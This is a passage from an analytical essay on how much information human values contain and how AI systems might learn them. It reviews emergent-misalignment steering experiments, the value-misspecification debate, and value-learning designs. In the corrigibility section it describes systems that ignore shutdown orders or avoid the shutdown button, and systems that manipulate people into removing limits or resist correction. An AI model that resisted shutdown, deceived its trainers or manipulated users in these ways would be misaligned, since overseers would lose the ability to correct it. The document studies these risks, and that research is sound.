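A comment under the post adds stronger evidence from emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. It might recommend crimes to someone who only asked how to make money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, each a direction in the space of possible activity. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had increased most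 after training on bad advice, and tried adding each one to the original model.

Ten of the features controlled misbehaviour most strongly. Adding the strongest, called the "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. Training on about 200 harmless examples also restored good behaviour in a model that had learned to write insecure code.

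Later work suggests that there is more than one such direction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 7% and 27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. One feature alone made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Features chosen at random from those that changed most had almost no effect. But about a fifth of the features selected by meaning could cause misbehaviour, and they caused different kinds. In one model, for example, one feature produced dreams of world domination and another produced strict rules about how men and women should behave.

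Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in a model before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded the difference in its activity. For each of four subjects, he kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that captured most of the difference. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. Blocking these directions during training on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. These results come from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the bad advice itself, so the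 method may block more than the general turn to bad behaviour.

These studies are good evidence that a few directions control whether a trained model behaves like a helpful assistant or a villain. That distinction is coarse, since most hard questions about values, such as how to weigh a friend's secret against a stranger's safety, arise between people who are neither reckless nor malicious. None of the experiments tested how many directions such questions require.

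### One direction for "elephant"

Another commenter objects that none of this shows that goodness is simple. A model probably also has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the information about elephants. Likewise, a "goodness" direction represents how good something is on a scale the model has already learned, and contains almost no information about the scale. A single dimension can need a long description, as with the reward function that scores jokes.

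The first commenter accepts the distinction and replies with an upper limit. The model's concept of goodness must be stored somewhere in its weights. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte each, and everything else the model has learned has to fit in the same space. So a decent approximation of goodness takes at most 8 gigabytes, and presumably far less, though that is a guess because nobody has measured what fraction of a model's weights deals with any one concept. The limit is about ten times the size of the human genome, and it applies only if the model has learned what people mean by goodness.

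Both commenters can be right because they have different learners in mind. Nadaf's four directions take about 41 kilobytes to write down at 16 bits per number, but this description is conditional on the model and is useful only to someone who already has it. A learner that starts with such a model may need very few examples, as the five examples for humour and the 200 for good behaviour suggest. A learner that starts without it has to learn the scale first, and the number of directions is almost no help in estimating how much data that takes.

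### Inferring values from other values

Relationships among a person's values, like features of text, could reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a learner can work out many of a person's values from her other values. He starts from the problem that people care about far more than they ever show. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. They help less with unprecedented events, and a more capable system can cause more of those.

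Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because anyone who values their health wouldn't. He expresses this reasoning with the formula

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

The value of an outcome o to a person is r(o), how much she values it for its own sake, plus the difference she expects it to make to each of the other things she cares about. Suppose Miriam rates catching the flu at −100 and not catching it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccine's impact is then −5 − (−15) = 10. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, she values getting vaccinated at −2 + 10 = 8 overall.

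A standard IRL system can't reason this way. If it observes Miriam getting vaccinated, it may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and so might offer her another injection. From that conclusion, it can't infer that she would also like to avoid sitting next to someone with a cough.

A learner could need far less data if a few basic values determine the rest. Suppose a person cares about 1,000 outcomes, but only because they affect ten basic ones. At 6 bits per value, a list of all 1,000 takes 6,000 bits, and the ten basic values take 60. The learner also needs up to 10,000 links between the outcomes and the basic values, but most of these are ordinary facts, such as that vaccines prevent flu, which it can learn without watching her. The links also let it infer the values of outcomes she has never faced, where more observations of her behaviour wouldn't help. This structure would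 also plausibly explain why the values of different outcomes are related, whereas Marklund and colleagues assumed for their largest bounds that they are unrelated.

De Font-Reaulx goes too far in concluding that human values are not irreducibly complex. The complexity thesis is about the things people want for their own sake, and the formula doesn't limit how many of those there are. It simplifies only the things people want as a means to something else. His examples of what people value include fast cars, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Some of these may derive from a few basic values, but he doesn't show that they do, and he reports no experiments.

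The method also depends on what the person believes. Miriam may have had the vaccine to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted, and the learner needs her reasons to follow the links in the right direction. If her beliefs are false, the learner has to use either hers or the correct ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should use for a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is harmless and would otherwise stop.

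Links between values might help to expose biases. A customer might offer more for a box of chocolates after drawing a raffle ticket numbered 88. No belief about the world connects the number to the chocolates, so the extra money doesn't follow from anything else she wants, and a learner could treat such isolated patterns as suspect. But her liking for chocolate doesn't follow from anything else she wants either, so the learner would still have to know which of the two to count as a value.

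## How much complexity is left once a model has learned from human text?

A learner that starts from a language model already has a great deal of information about values, because people have written so much about what they want and why. If M is the model, then

K(values) ≤ K(M) + K(values | M) + c.

K(M) can be gigabytes, but K(values | M) may be tiny. If the model has learned a concept that closely matches a person's values, the learner needs only a pointer, a short description that picks out that concept. For example, specifying one of the 2.1 million features in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o takes only 21 bits.

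### How little a trained model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information a developer has to add to a model before it does a task well. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min{ len(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ },

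where P is a program and δ is the required score. Nobody can compute this minimum, so they wrote programs in Python and measured their length, including any prompts, training examples or changes to the weights, but not the standard libraries. Each program gives an upper bound.

Before adaptation, the three tested models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. The best scores for following detailed instructions required much larger programs, of slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

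The length of the program needed depends on how developers have already trained the model. After learning only to predict text, the small model SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes of additions to reach its best maths score of 58%. After its developers tuned it as an assistant, it reached 83%, and additions beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. The tuning data included training problems for the same maths test, which may explain part of the gain. Tuning had moved information from the program into the model. Something similar probably happens with values. "Which of these outcomes is better?" is a very short program for a tuned assistant, partly because its developers have already chosen which kinds of answers to reward.

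None of these tasks measured human values, and the method would be hard to extend to values because they have no answer key, as maths problems do. Someone would first have to decide whose answers are correct and whether those answers should include people's biases.

Earlier work tested more directly whether a model's concepts help it learn values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each was. They also asked people and 20 language models how similar the actions were. A simple learner then used one model's similarity judgements to guess which actions people would rate highly. It chose among 25 of the actions, with people's ratings as rewards, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

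Learners whose similarity judgements were closer to people's earned more reward and chose fewer immoral actions in both phases. A learner that loses points for stealing sweets, for example, will avoid other kinds of theft only if it regards them as similar. The pattern held for most of the ten values that Wynn and colleagues tested, including honesty and fairness. When the reward was the length of each description in characters, however, human-like similarity judgements were not the best. In a simulation with artificial scores, a learner whose similarity judgements were too far from the correct ones did worse than a learner that ignored similarity.

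These results support the idea that human-like concepts reduce what remains to be learned. But the ratings were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the learning target was average opinion. The experiment doesn't show whether the learners could have learned anything else.

### Choosing among nearby concepts

Suppose a woman asks a language model to review her business plan, which has a serious flaw. She would rate praise highest, although she has asked for blunt criticism. Most people in her position would like some of each, and looking back a year later, she would be most grateful for a warning that made her drop the plan. The model can probably predict all four preferences, so it has concepts close to approval, stated preference, average opinion and considered judgement. If she had asked for the capital of France, all four would have led to the same reply.

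If these four concepts are equally likely to be the right one, choosing between them takes only 2 bits, but it is hard to find data that contain those bits. Suppose approval and considered judgement disagree on one request in 100, and a developer collects 10,000 ratings. About 100 ratings will concern requests on which the two disagree, and those ratings will follow approval, because approval produced them. Collecting more ratings makes the learner more confident in the wrong concept, as watching more lunches did when the learner misunderstood the canteen customer.

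A developer could instead describe the concept in words, such as "what she would want after thinking it over with all the facts". The description is short, but the model's interpretation of it depends on what the model has learned about careful thought. Human text includes many conclusions people reached after reflection, and many more they reached without it. On questions nobody has thought about carefully, the model has to extrapolate, and may not reach the conclusions people would have reached.

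Researchers often make this choice without discussing it. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that most don't define values and instead rely heavily on preferences. This risks reducing complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that developers who replace human raters with other models will leave people fewer ways to contest the result.

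### The debate over GPT-4

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person uses a machine that can make chosen outcomes more likely, and asks it to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her out. The wish didn't include her safety, and a full description of what the person wanted would be very long.

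Today's language models would understand such a request, and some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about the difficulty of alignment. Members of MIRI replied that they had always expected capable AI systems to understand people, and that the hard part was making the systems care. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepts that reply but thinks it overlooks the further task of specifying human values in a form people can use. Such a specification is a function people can query to find out how good any outcome is. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or say nothing.

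Barnett argues that MIRI expected this task to be hard and gave the complexity of value as a central reason. He quotes a 2016 paper by MIRI's Nate Soares, which says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of how an AI system could go wrong. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it gives reasonable answers when they ask whether an outcome is good. Barnett therefore expects later models to provide a function that judges outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person does. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He thinks the complexity thesis now shows only that an AI system has to learn values instead of having programmers write them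 by hand.

MIRI's side had partly anticipated the idea of a short pointer. An Arbital page that Barnett quotes suggests that a function for working out human values from all the available evidence could be much simpler than the values themselves, but it adds that every formal proposal for such a function had failed as of 2017. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that GPT-4's skill with language came earlier than he and Yudkowsky had expected.

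Yudkowsky replied, as in his note of May 2024, that his point was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, not what the system can predict. He has suggested that it might take a few tens of thousands of bits, and used 13,333 bits (less than 2 kilobytes) as an illustration. People might even enter the bits by hand as yes-or-no answers. He thinks the trouble is that nobody knows how to make a powerful system pursue what those bits describe, and that a longer description leaves more room for error. Barnett objected that he had never said MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand people, and that GPT-4 both understands people's intentions and carries them out.

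A program that asks GPT-4 what is good would be very short. One critic points out that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would also be short, and few people would expect it to make a superintelligent system safe. The comparison is only partly fair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside the system could follow all of the system's reasoning. Neither program settles whether the system would act on the answer.

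Ordinary human accuracy may also be too low for a system that searches very widely for high scores. Suppose the model wrongly gives full marks to one bad outcome in 10,000, while one outcome in 100,000 deserves them. Among a million outcomes, about 100 bad ones and ten excellent ones would get full marks, so a system that picked at random from these would choose a bad one about 91% of the time. The model would still be right about nearly all the outcomes. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and he is probably right about a system that chooses among a few ordinary plans. But Marklund and colleagues found that the required accuracy rises with the system's power.

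### Why knowing a value may not be enough

Yudkowsky's defenders argue that a system's beliefs are likely to improve more reliably than its preferences. False beliefs about chemistry make its experiments fail, and the same bad reasoning will probably cause mistakes elsewhere, but its experiments can work perfectly well even if it doesn't care about human welfare. Learning half of human values also doesn't automatically push it towards the other half. Complexity therefore matters because it adds to an already difficult task, even if it isn't the source of the difficulty.

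Critics answer that developers decide what training punishes. If half of the training examples test conduct, bad conduct lowers the system's score as much as bad chemistry does. The feedback can also become more detailed. A model that has learned never to lie will lose points for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, and can learn the exception. This is a good reply for situations that the training covers, but it is weaker where a system could behave well during training for the wrong reason, such as wanting approval or expecting to pursue another goal later, because it would score the same as a system that behaved well for the right reason.

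A better model of the world doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose between goals, because it shortens the descriptions of many goals at once. Suppose that, given a weak model, considered judgement takes 400 bits to describe and approval takes 390. Given a stronger one, they might take 40 and 30. Under the prior 2^(−K), approval starts out 1,024 times more likely in both cases, because only the difference in length matters when two goals fit the training data equally well. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real difference, and it could favour considered judgement.

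A model can learn a concept without that concept controlling what it writes, as an early version of ChatGPT showed. One user asked it every week for a poem that didn't rhyme, and for about a year it kept producing rhymes. When he complained, it could identify which words rhymed, but then it rhymed again. An older and much weaker model that hadn't been through the same tuning had no trouble with the request. Something in the tuning probably caused the problem, though OpenAI never explained it. Later models did better.

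Barnett seems right that language models have made it much easier to specify values for everyday situations, and his critics seem right that this is only part of the problem. The size of the remaining part is harder to judge, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model pursues a value or has only learned to act in line with it. One commenter also raised this point against Yudkowsky's side, asking how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own.

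### Deep values and shallow preferences

A pointer that a learner infers from examples can also point to the wrong concept. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models interpret choices that have two possible explanations. It combined 11 deep values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition, with 20 shallow preferences, such as formal or informal language. The deep values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and people had rated the shallow preferences as matters of taste.

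Each test starts with 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. Either feature could explain every choice. The model then has to predict whether the user would prefer an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the deep value (here, avoiding harm), so a model that guessed at random would get 0.5.

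Nine models (three versions of GPT-4.1, two of GPT-4o, two of Gemini 2.0 and two of Llama 3) gave about 105,000 usable answers. They scored 0.30 overall, and each model scored below chance.

| Model, from highest basic score to lowest | Basic question | Told to follow the deep value | With reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
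| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five pairs that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared. Explicit instructions raised the average to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the shallow features. The value being tested made more difference. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, and did worst on fidelity and self-improvement.

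Forty examples helped no more than five. We would expect this even from a learner that reasoned well, because none of the examples separates the two explanations. The score therefore shows which explanation the models favour before they have relevant evidence. If we treat the score of 0.30 as a probability, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of the shallow explanation, as if its description were about 1.2 bits shorter. One or two choices that separated the features might overcome such a small difference. The benchmark's examples never include such choices, so it doesn't show whether the models would learn from them.

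The deep value also isn't obviously the right answer. Someone who always picks formal tools may like formality itself, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable. In a related check, people predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred. The models also did well when they were told which values the options expressed. This ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the result with explicit instructions, because the models were told to follow the deep value and still mostly followed the shallow one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

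For the short-pointer argument, this suggests that naming a concept works much better than having a model infer it from someone's choices. A developer who relies on choices has to look for cases where the likely explanations predict different choices.

### Whether models separate values from biases

A model could have a good concept of human values and still misread people's choices if it expected them to make too few mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large set of real human decisions. The predictions matched those decisions less closely than they matched expected value theory, under which people choose whatever pays most on average. If people can choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the theory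 predicts that everyone will take the gamble, because it pays $50 on average, but many would take the $40.

Taking the $40 isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person can reasonably dislike risk. A learner that models her as maximising her average winnings has to treat her caution as noise or explain it by something other than a dislike of risk.

Liu and colleagues also found that models' interpretations of other people's decisions were highly correlated with people's own interpretations of them. Like the models, people tend to assume that others are rational. This is encouraging for the short-pointer argument, because it suggests that models have learned some of the normative assumptions people use to understand each other. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. But a pointer to "what people would say she wants" also includes people's tendency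 to overlook one another's biases.

Models have biases that don't always match human ones, which matters if a developer uses a model's answers in place of a person's. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers six areas from psychology to game theory, reports that models cooperate more than people do and differ less from one another. A group of simulated people could therefore misrepresent average opinion.

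The difference between beliefs and preferences may arise because many belief questions have a correct answer, which training can reward. There is usually no correct answer to how much someone should dislike a loss, so a model that gets better at imitating people will reproduce their loss aversion whether or not they would endorse it. Bini and colleagues found that asking models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. The effect of such a short request suggests that the models can already produce both biased and rational answers. The request is suitable for correcting anchoring, but before using it on someone's fear of losing her home, a developer would have to know whether that fear is a bias.

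## What should a value-learning system assume about complexity and biases?

Even if a developer can't tell whether a woman's fear of losing her home is a bias, the system has to serve that fear, correct it or stay unsure about it. The main designs for value learners make different assumptions, and each fails when its assumption is false.

| Design | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on complexity | The person's values fit a chosen list of features | The system ignores whatever the list leaves out |
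| Prior over many complexities | Shorter descriptions are more likely, in the designer's chosen language | Data can't break ties between preferences and biases |
| Normative assumptions about content | The designer's judgements about errors are right and extend to new cases | The system corrects real preferences or serves biases |
| Lasting uncertainty, with deference to people | The true reward function is among the candidates | The system grows confident in a wrong candidate and stops deferring |

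### Fixed limits and wide priors

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a learner whose list of features is too short or too long. A person orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Her reward is a weighted sum of ten features, and she gives better orders more often than worse ones, as in the Boltzmann formula. The robot estimates the weights from her orders, then takes the action that scores best on its estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

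Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with only the relevant ones, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few.

An example adapted from the paper shows why missing features lead to disobedience. A robot scores lunches only on taste and healthiness, and the three lunches score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A woman orders the middle one because the highest-scoring one contains nuts and her friend has an allergy. Whatever weights the robot tries, the middle lunch totals 0 and one of the others totals at least as much. No weights make her order the single best choice, so the robot overrules her.

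However, the advice to add features assumes that people make only random mistakes. In the simulations, the estimated weight of an irrelevant feature shrank towards zero as more orders came in. In the canteen, the weight of "is at eye level" would not shrink, because the customer always takes whatever is at eye level. Adding that feature would make the learner record her bias as a taste.

A designer can avoid a fixed limit on complexity by giving accounts of every size some probability, so that the allowed complexity grows with the evidence. For the shopper whose 1,000 choices a learner tried to summarise with rules, the account with ten rules takes 180 more bits to state than the account with one. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, it therefore starts out 2¹⁸⁰ times less likely. But it needs 436 fewer bits to list the choices its rules get wrong, so after 1,000 choices it is 2²⁵⁶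 times more likely.

No amount of data changes the odds that an anchoring rule belongs in the reward function rather than the planner. A learner that keeps both hypotheses at least represents this uncertainty, which is better than choosing one arbitrarily.

Wide priors are also hard to compute with. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a version of IRL in which a person and a system pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.) Real systems would have to approximate, and an approximation can leave out something important, as a short list of features can.

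### Assumptions about content

Behaviour alone doesn't show which patterns are errors, so a designer has to add that information. One way is to label examples, such as "the effect of the raffle ticket is a bias", and let the learner generalise. This works if biases resemble each other more than they resemble preferences. But anchoring, hindsight bias and racial prejudice have little in common, and prejudice may look more like an ordinary dislike than like anchoring. A few labels for anchoring might teach the learner nothing about prejudice.

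Another way is to compare what people do with what they approve of. The canteen customer may approve one evening of a system that would hand her fruit, then take cake at noon the next day. The gap suggests that position affects her choices more than her judgement. A designer who trusts her approval over her choice is still making a normative assumption, and can't use the comparison to find biases that affect both. For example, a customer who draws ticket 88 may offer $20 and also approve of paying it.

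Armstrong's research agenda of 2019 relies on assumptions about what happens in people's minds. As the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains, the AI system does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the procedure for combining the results. The basic unit is a partial preference, which is a comparison someone makes in her head between situations that differ in one respect, such as walking home safely or being mugged. *Partial preferences and models* separates the foreground variables she is thinking about, x, from the background variables she isn't, y. She prefers x₁ to x₂ if she judges that

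x₁ + y is better than x₂ + y for every y,

where + combines the foreground and background into a complete world.

Armstrong's normative assumption is that preferences consist of these comparisons. His impossibility result with Mindermann doesn't apply to them, because they are part of a person's thinking and not of her policy. The system would gather them by working out how she would answer short hypothetical questions, since a long or leading question can create the preference it asks about. It would weight each partial preference by how strongly she holds it, and give less weight to those about extreme situations because people know so little about such situations.

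The system then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong considers something close to a minimum instead of a sum, so that large gains elsewhere can't make up for losing one of them.

Meta-preferences adjust the weights of desires, so a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong desire. Suppose the canteen customer's desire for cake has a weight of 6, her desire for fruit has a weight of 4, and she wishes she were less tempted by whatever is in front of her. If that wish is strong enough to take 3 off the weight of cake, fruit outweighs cake by 4 to 3. If it takes off only 1, cake still outweighs fruit by 5 to 4.

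The agenda sets no limit on complexity, and the resulting utility function could draw on millions of partial preferences, most of them hypothetical. Simplicity matters when the system extends groups of these preferences to new situations, because a utility function could match every partial preference exactly and still be useless anywhere else. If a person wants her morals to be simple, the system also takes that meta-preference into account.

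The system removes or discounts biases at several points. The raffle ticket raises the customer's offer, but she doesn't compare worlds by it, so it never becomes a partial preference. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system keeps his preferences for happiness and respect and discards his wish for the date. If a person has a general wish to be free of bias, the system gives less weight to whatever they would recognise as a bias. However, Armstrong doesn't treat cruelty as a bias, so a bigot's utility function would still be bigoted.

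### Objections to the agenda

Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. Many of its steps remain vague. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent, suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. Extending them to all worlds is harder still. For instance, the system would have to know which physical systems are conscious to extend a preference for conscious happiness, and Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do that.

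*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to utility functions in general, because they neglect the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A single function has to set an exchange rate between a friend's trust and a stranger's safety, even if the person whose values it represents thinks there is no such rate. Armstrong defends utility functions on practical grounds, because he expects a system with one to keep its goals when it modifies itself, whereas less orderly preferences might drift.

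Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, sympathised with the project but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps that people could understand, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed features later did better. Steiner expected something similar in value learning. He compared Armstrong to an engineer who draws a dam before learning how concrete and water behave. He also distrusted the meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a system followed them literally.

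The success of language models since then supports Steiner on one point, because they can discuss people's wants and mistakes without a hand-built module for partial preferences. They still need normative assumptions, but they absorb them from their text and training instead of from a written list. A written list is easier to inspect, though probably less complete.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from 2022, Armstrong still denied that there is a "true essence of human value" for a system to discover. He described human values as extremely complex but finite, since they contain no more than everyone's judgements about every realistic short situation. His interest had moved to extending concepts into new situations. In one example, a system earns rewards for pictures of smiling people that all have the word "happy" written on them. Once it learns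 to change the words, it should identify the smiles and the text as two possible reasons for the reward and keep both possibilities open. He thought only experiments could show how well this would work for human values.

### Lasting uncertainty and deference

A system that keeps several possibilities open about what people value has a reason to let them correct it. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the system lets her stop the plan, and she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the average value is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5. If the system is instead 99% sure that the plan is worth 10, going ahead is worth 9.8 on average and letting her decide is worth only 9.4, so it no longer has a reason to defer.

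Milli and colleagues prove that, despite that loss of deference, a robot with the right model does at least as well, on average, as one that obeys every order. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

But a system also becomes confident when the truth is not among its candidates. The learner that treated the canteen customer's mistakes as noise put the odds at about 160,000 to 1 that she prefers cake. If she then asked for fruit, and the learner treated her request as one more noisy choice, the odds would fall only to about 60,000 to 1. It would conclude that she had probably made a slip, because its model cannot represent her reason for correcting it.

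Carey shows how much harm such a mistake can do. In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the system use 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better than the safe one for either value of θ, so the system takes it whatever the person says. θ is 1 in half of those cases, so she loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2.

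Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system treats the human's instruction to shut down as a mistake. If engineers make shutdown automatic, she can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This works until the system finds a way to avoid the situation in which the button is effective. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct version switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the system expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button carries some penalty. If avoiding the button brings even a slight gain, the system will avoid it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and not on a correct prior and reward function.

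Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot with a complete list of features nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, the list is probably incomplete, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

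Carey describes a case where such a test fails. If the system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it predicts the person's choices perfectly but performs the bad action itself. The test could also miss systematic biases. The canteen customer's lunches perfectly fit the hypothesis that she wants whatever is at eye level, so the test would not reveal the mistake.

A system can also remain uncertain about a person's goal when the person wants it to know. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that one choice can't always reveal a goal, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a system thinks a customer is equally likely to want only fruit or to be happy with either fruit or cake. She takes fruit. A customer who was happy with either would take fruit half the time, so the system's belief that she wants only fruit rises from 50% to 67%. If it had started at 10%,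 it would have risen to only 18%, and the system might still bring her cake. A person who knows this can help by saying what she wants or by making a choice that shows it clearly.

### Should a learner know people's biases?

All these designs work better with a good account of people's errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that such an account is itself dangerous. They consider two situations:

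- Developers are still working on a system that they intend to align. They add normative assumptions by trial and error, so for a while it has the wrong goals. If it becomes powerful during that time, it may resist further changes, and knowing how people react would help it do so.
- A system will never share people's values, but something limits its power. For example, it may only recommend videos. The better it can predict people, the more easily it can manipulate them into removing the limits.

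In both situations, Gorman and Armstrong think it is safest for the system to know as much as possible about what people want and as little as possible about their policy and irrationalities. A system that knows only what people want has to pursue its goals by offering them something they value in exchange, while one that knows only their weaknesses has to exploit them. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) extends the advice to systems of every level of power and alignment.

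They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender that tries to get a user to finish one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The user has a matching set of ten numbers. If Δ_R and Δ_p are the distances between the user and the video on the two sets of features, the chance of finishing the video is

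e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else. Only the preference features affect this reward.

A recommender with full information about the user got about 77% of its videos watched to the end but left the user worse off, with a reward of around −2.4. One that always picked the video the user would like best got 46% watched to the end, with a reward of around 3. A recommender given only the user's preferences at the start did less harm at first than one given only the user's irrationalities, but both learned the rest from experience and their rewards moved towards −2.4.

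The simulation is weaker evidence than these numbers make it seem. The user's reward depends only on preferences, so a recommender that starts out knowing them was always likely to do less harm. Whether the user loses at all depends on a constant that Gorman and Armstrong chose. A 77% chance of finishing implies a total squared distance of about 0.26. If the two sets of features contribute equally, Δ_R² is about 0.13, just above the 0.1 at which watching stops being worthwhile. If they had set that point at 0.15, the same recommender would have benefited the user. The biggest difference, between −2.4 and 3, is between two recommenders that both know the user's preferences but have different goals, so the goal matters more here than the knowledge.

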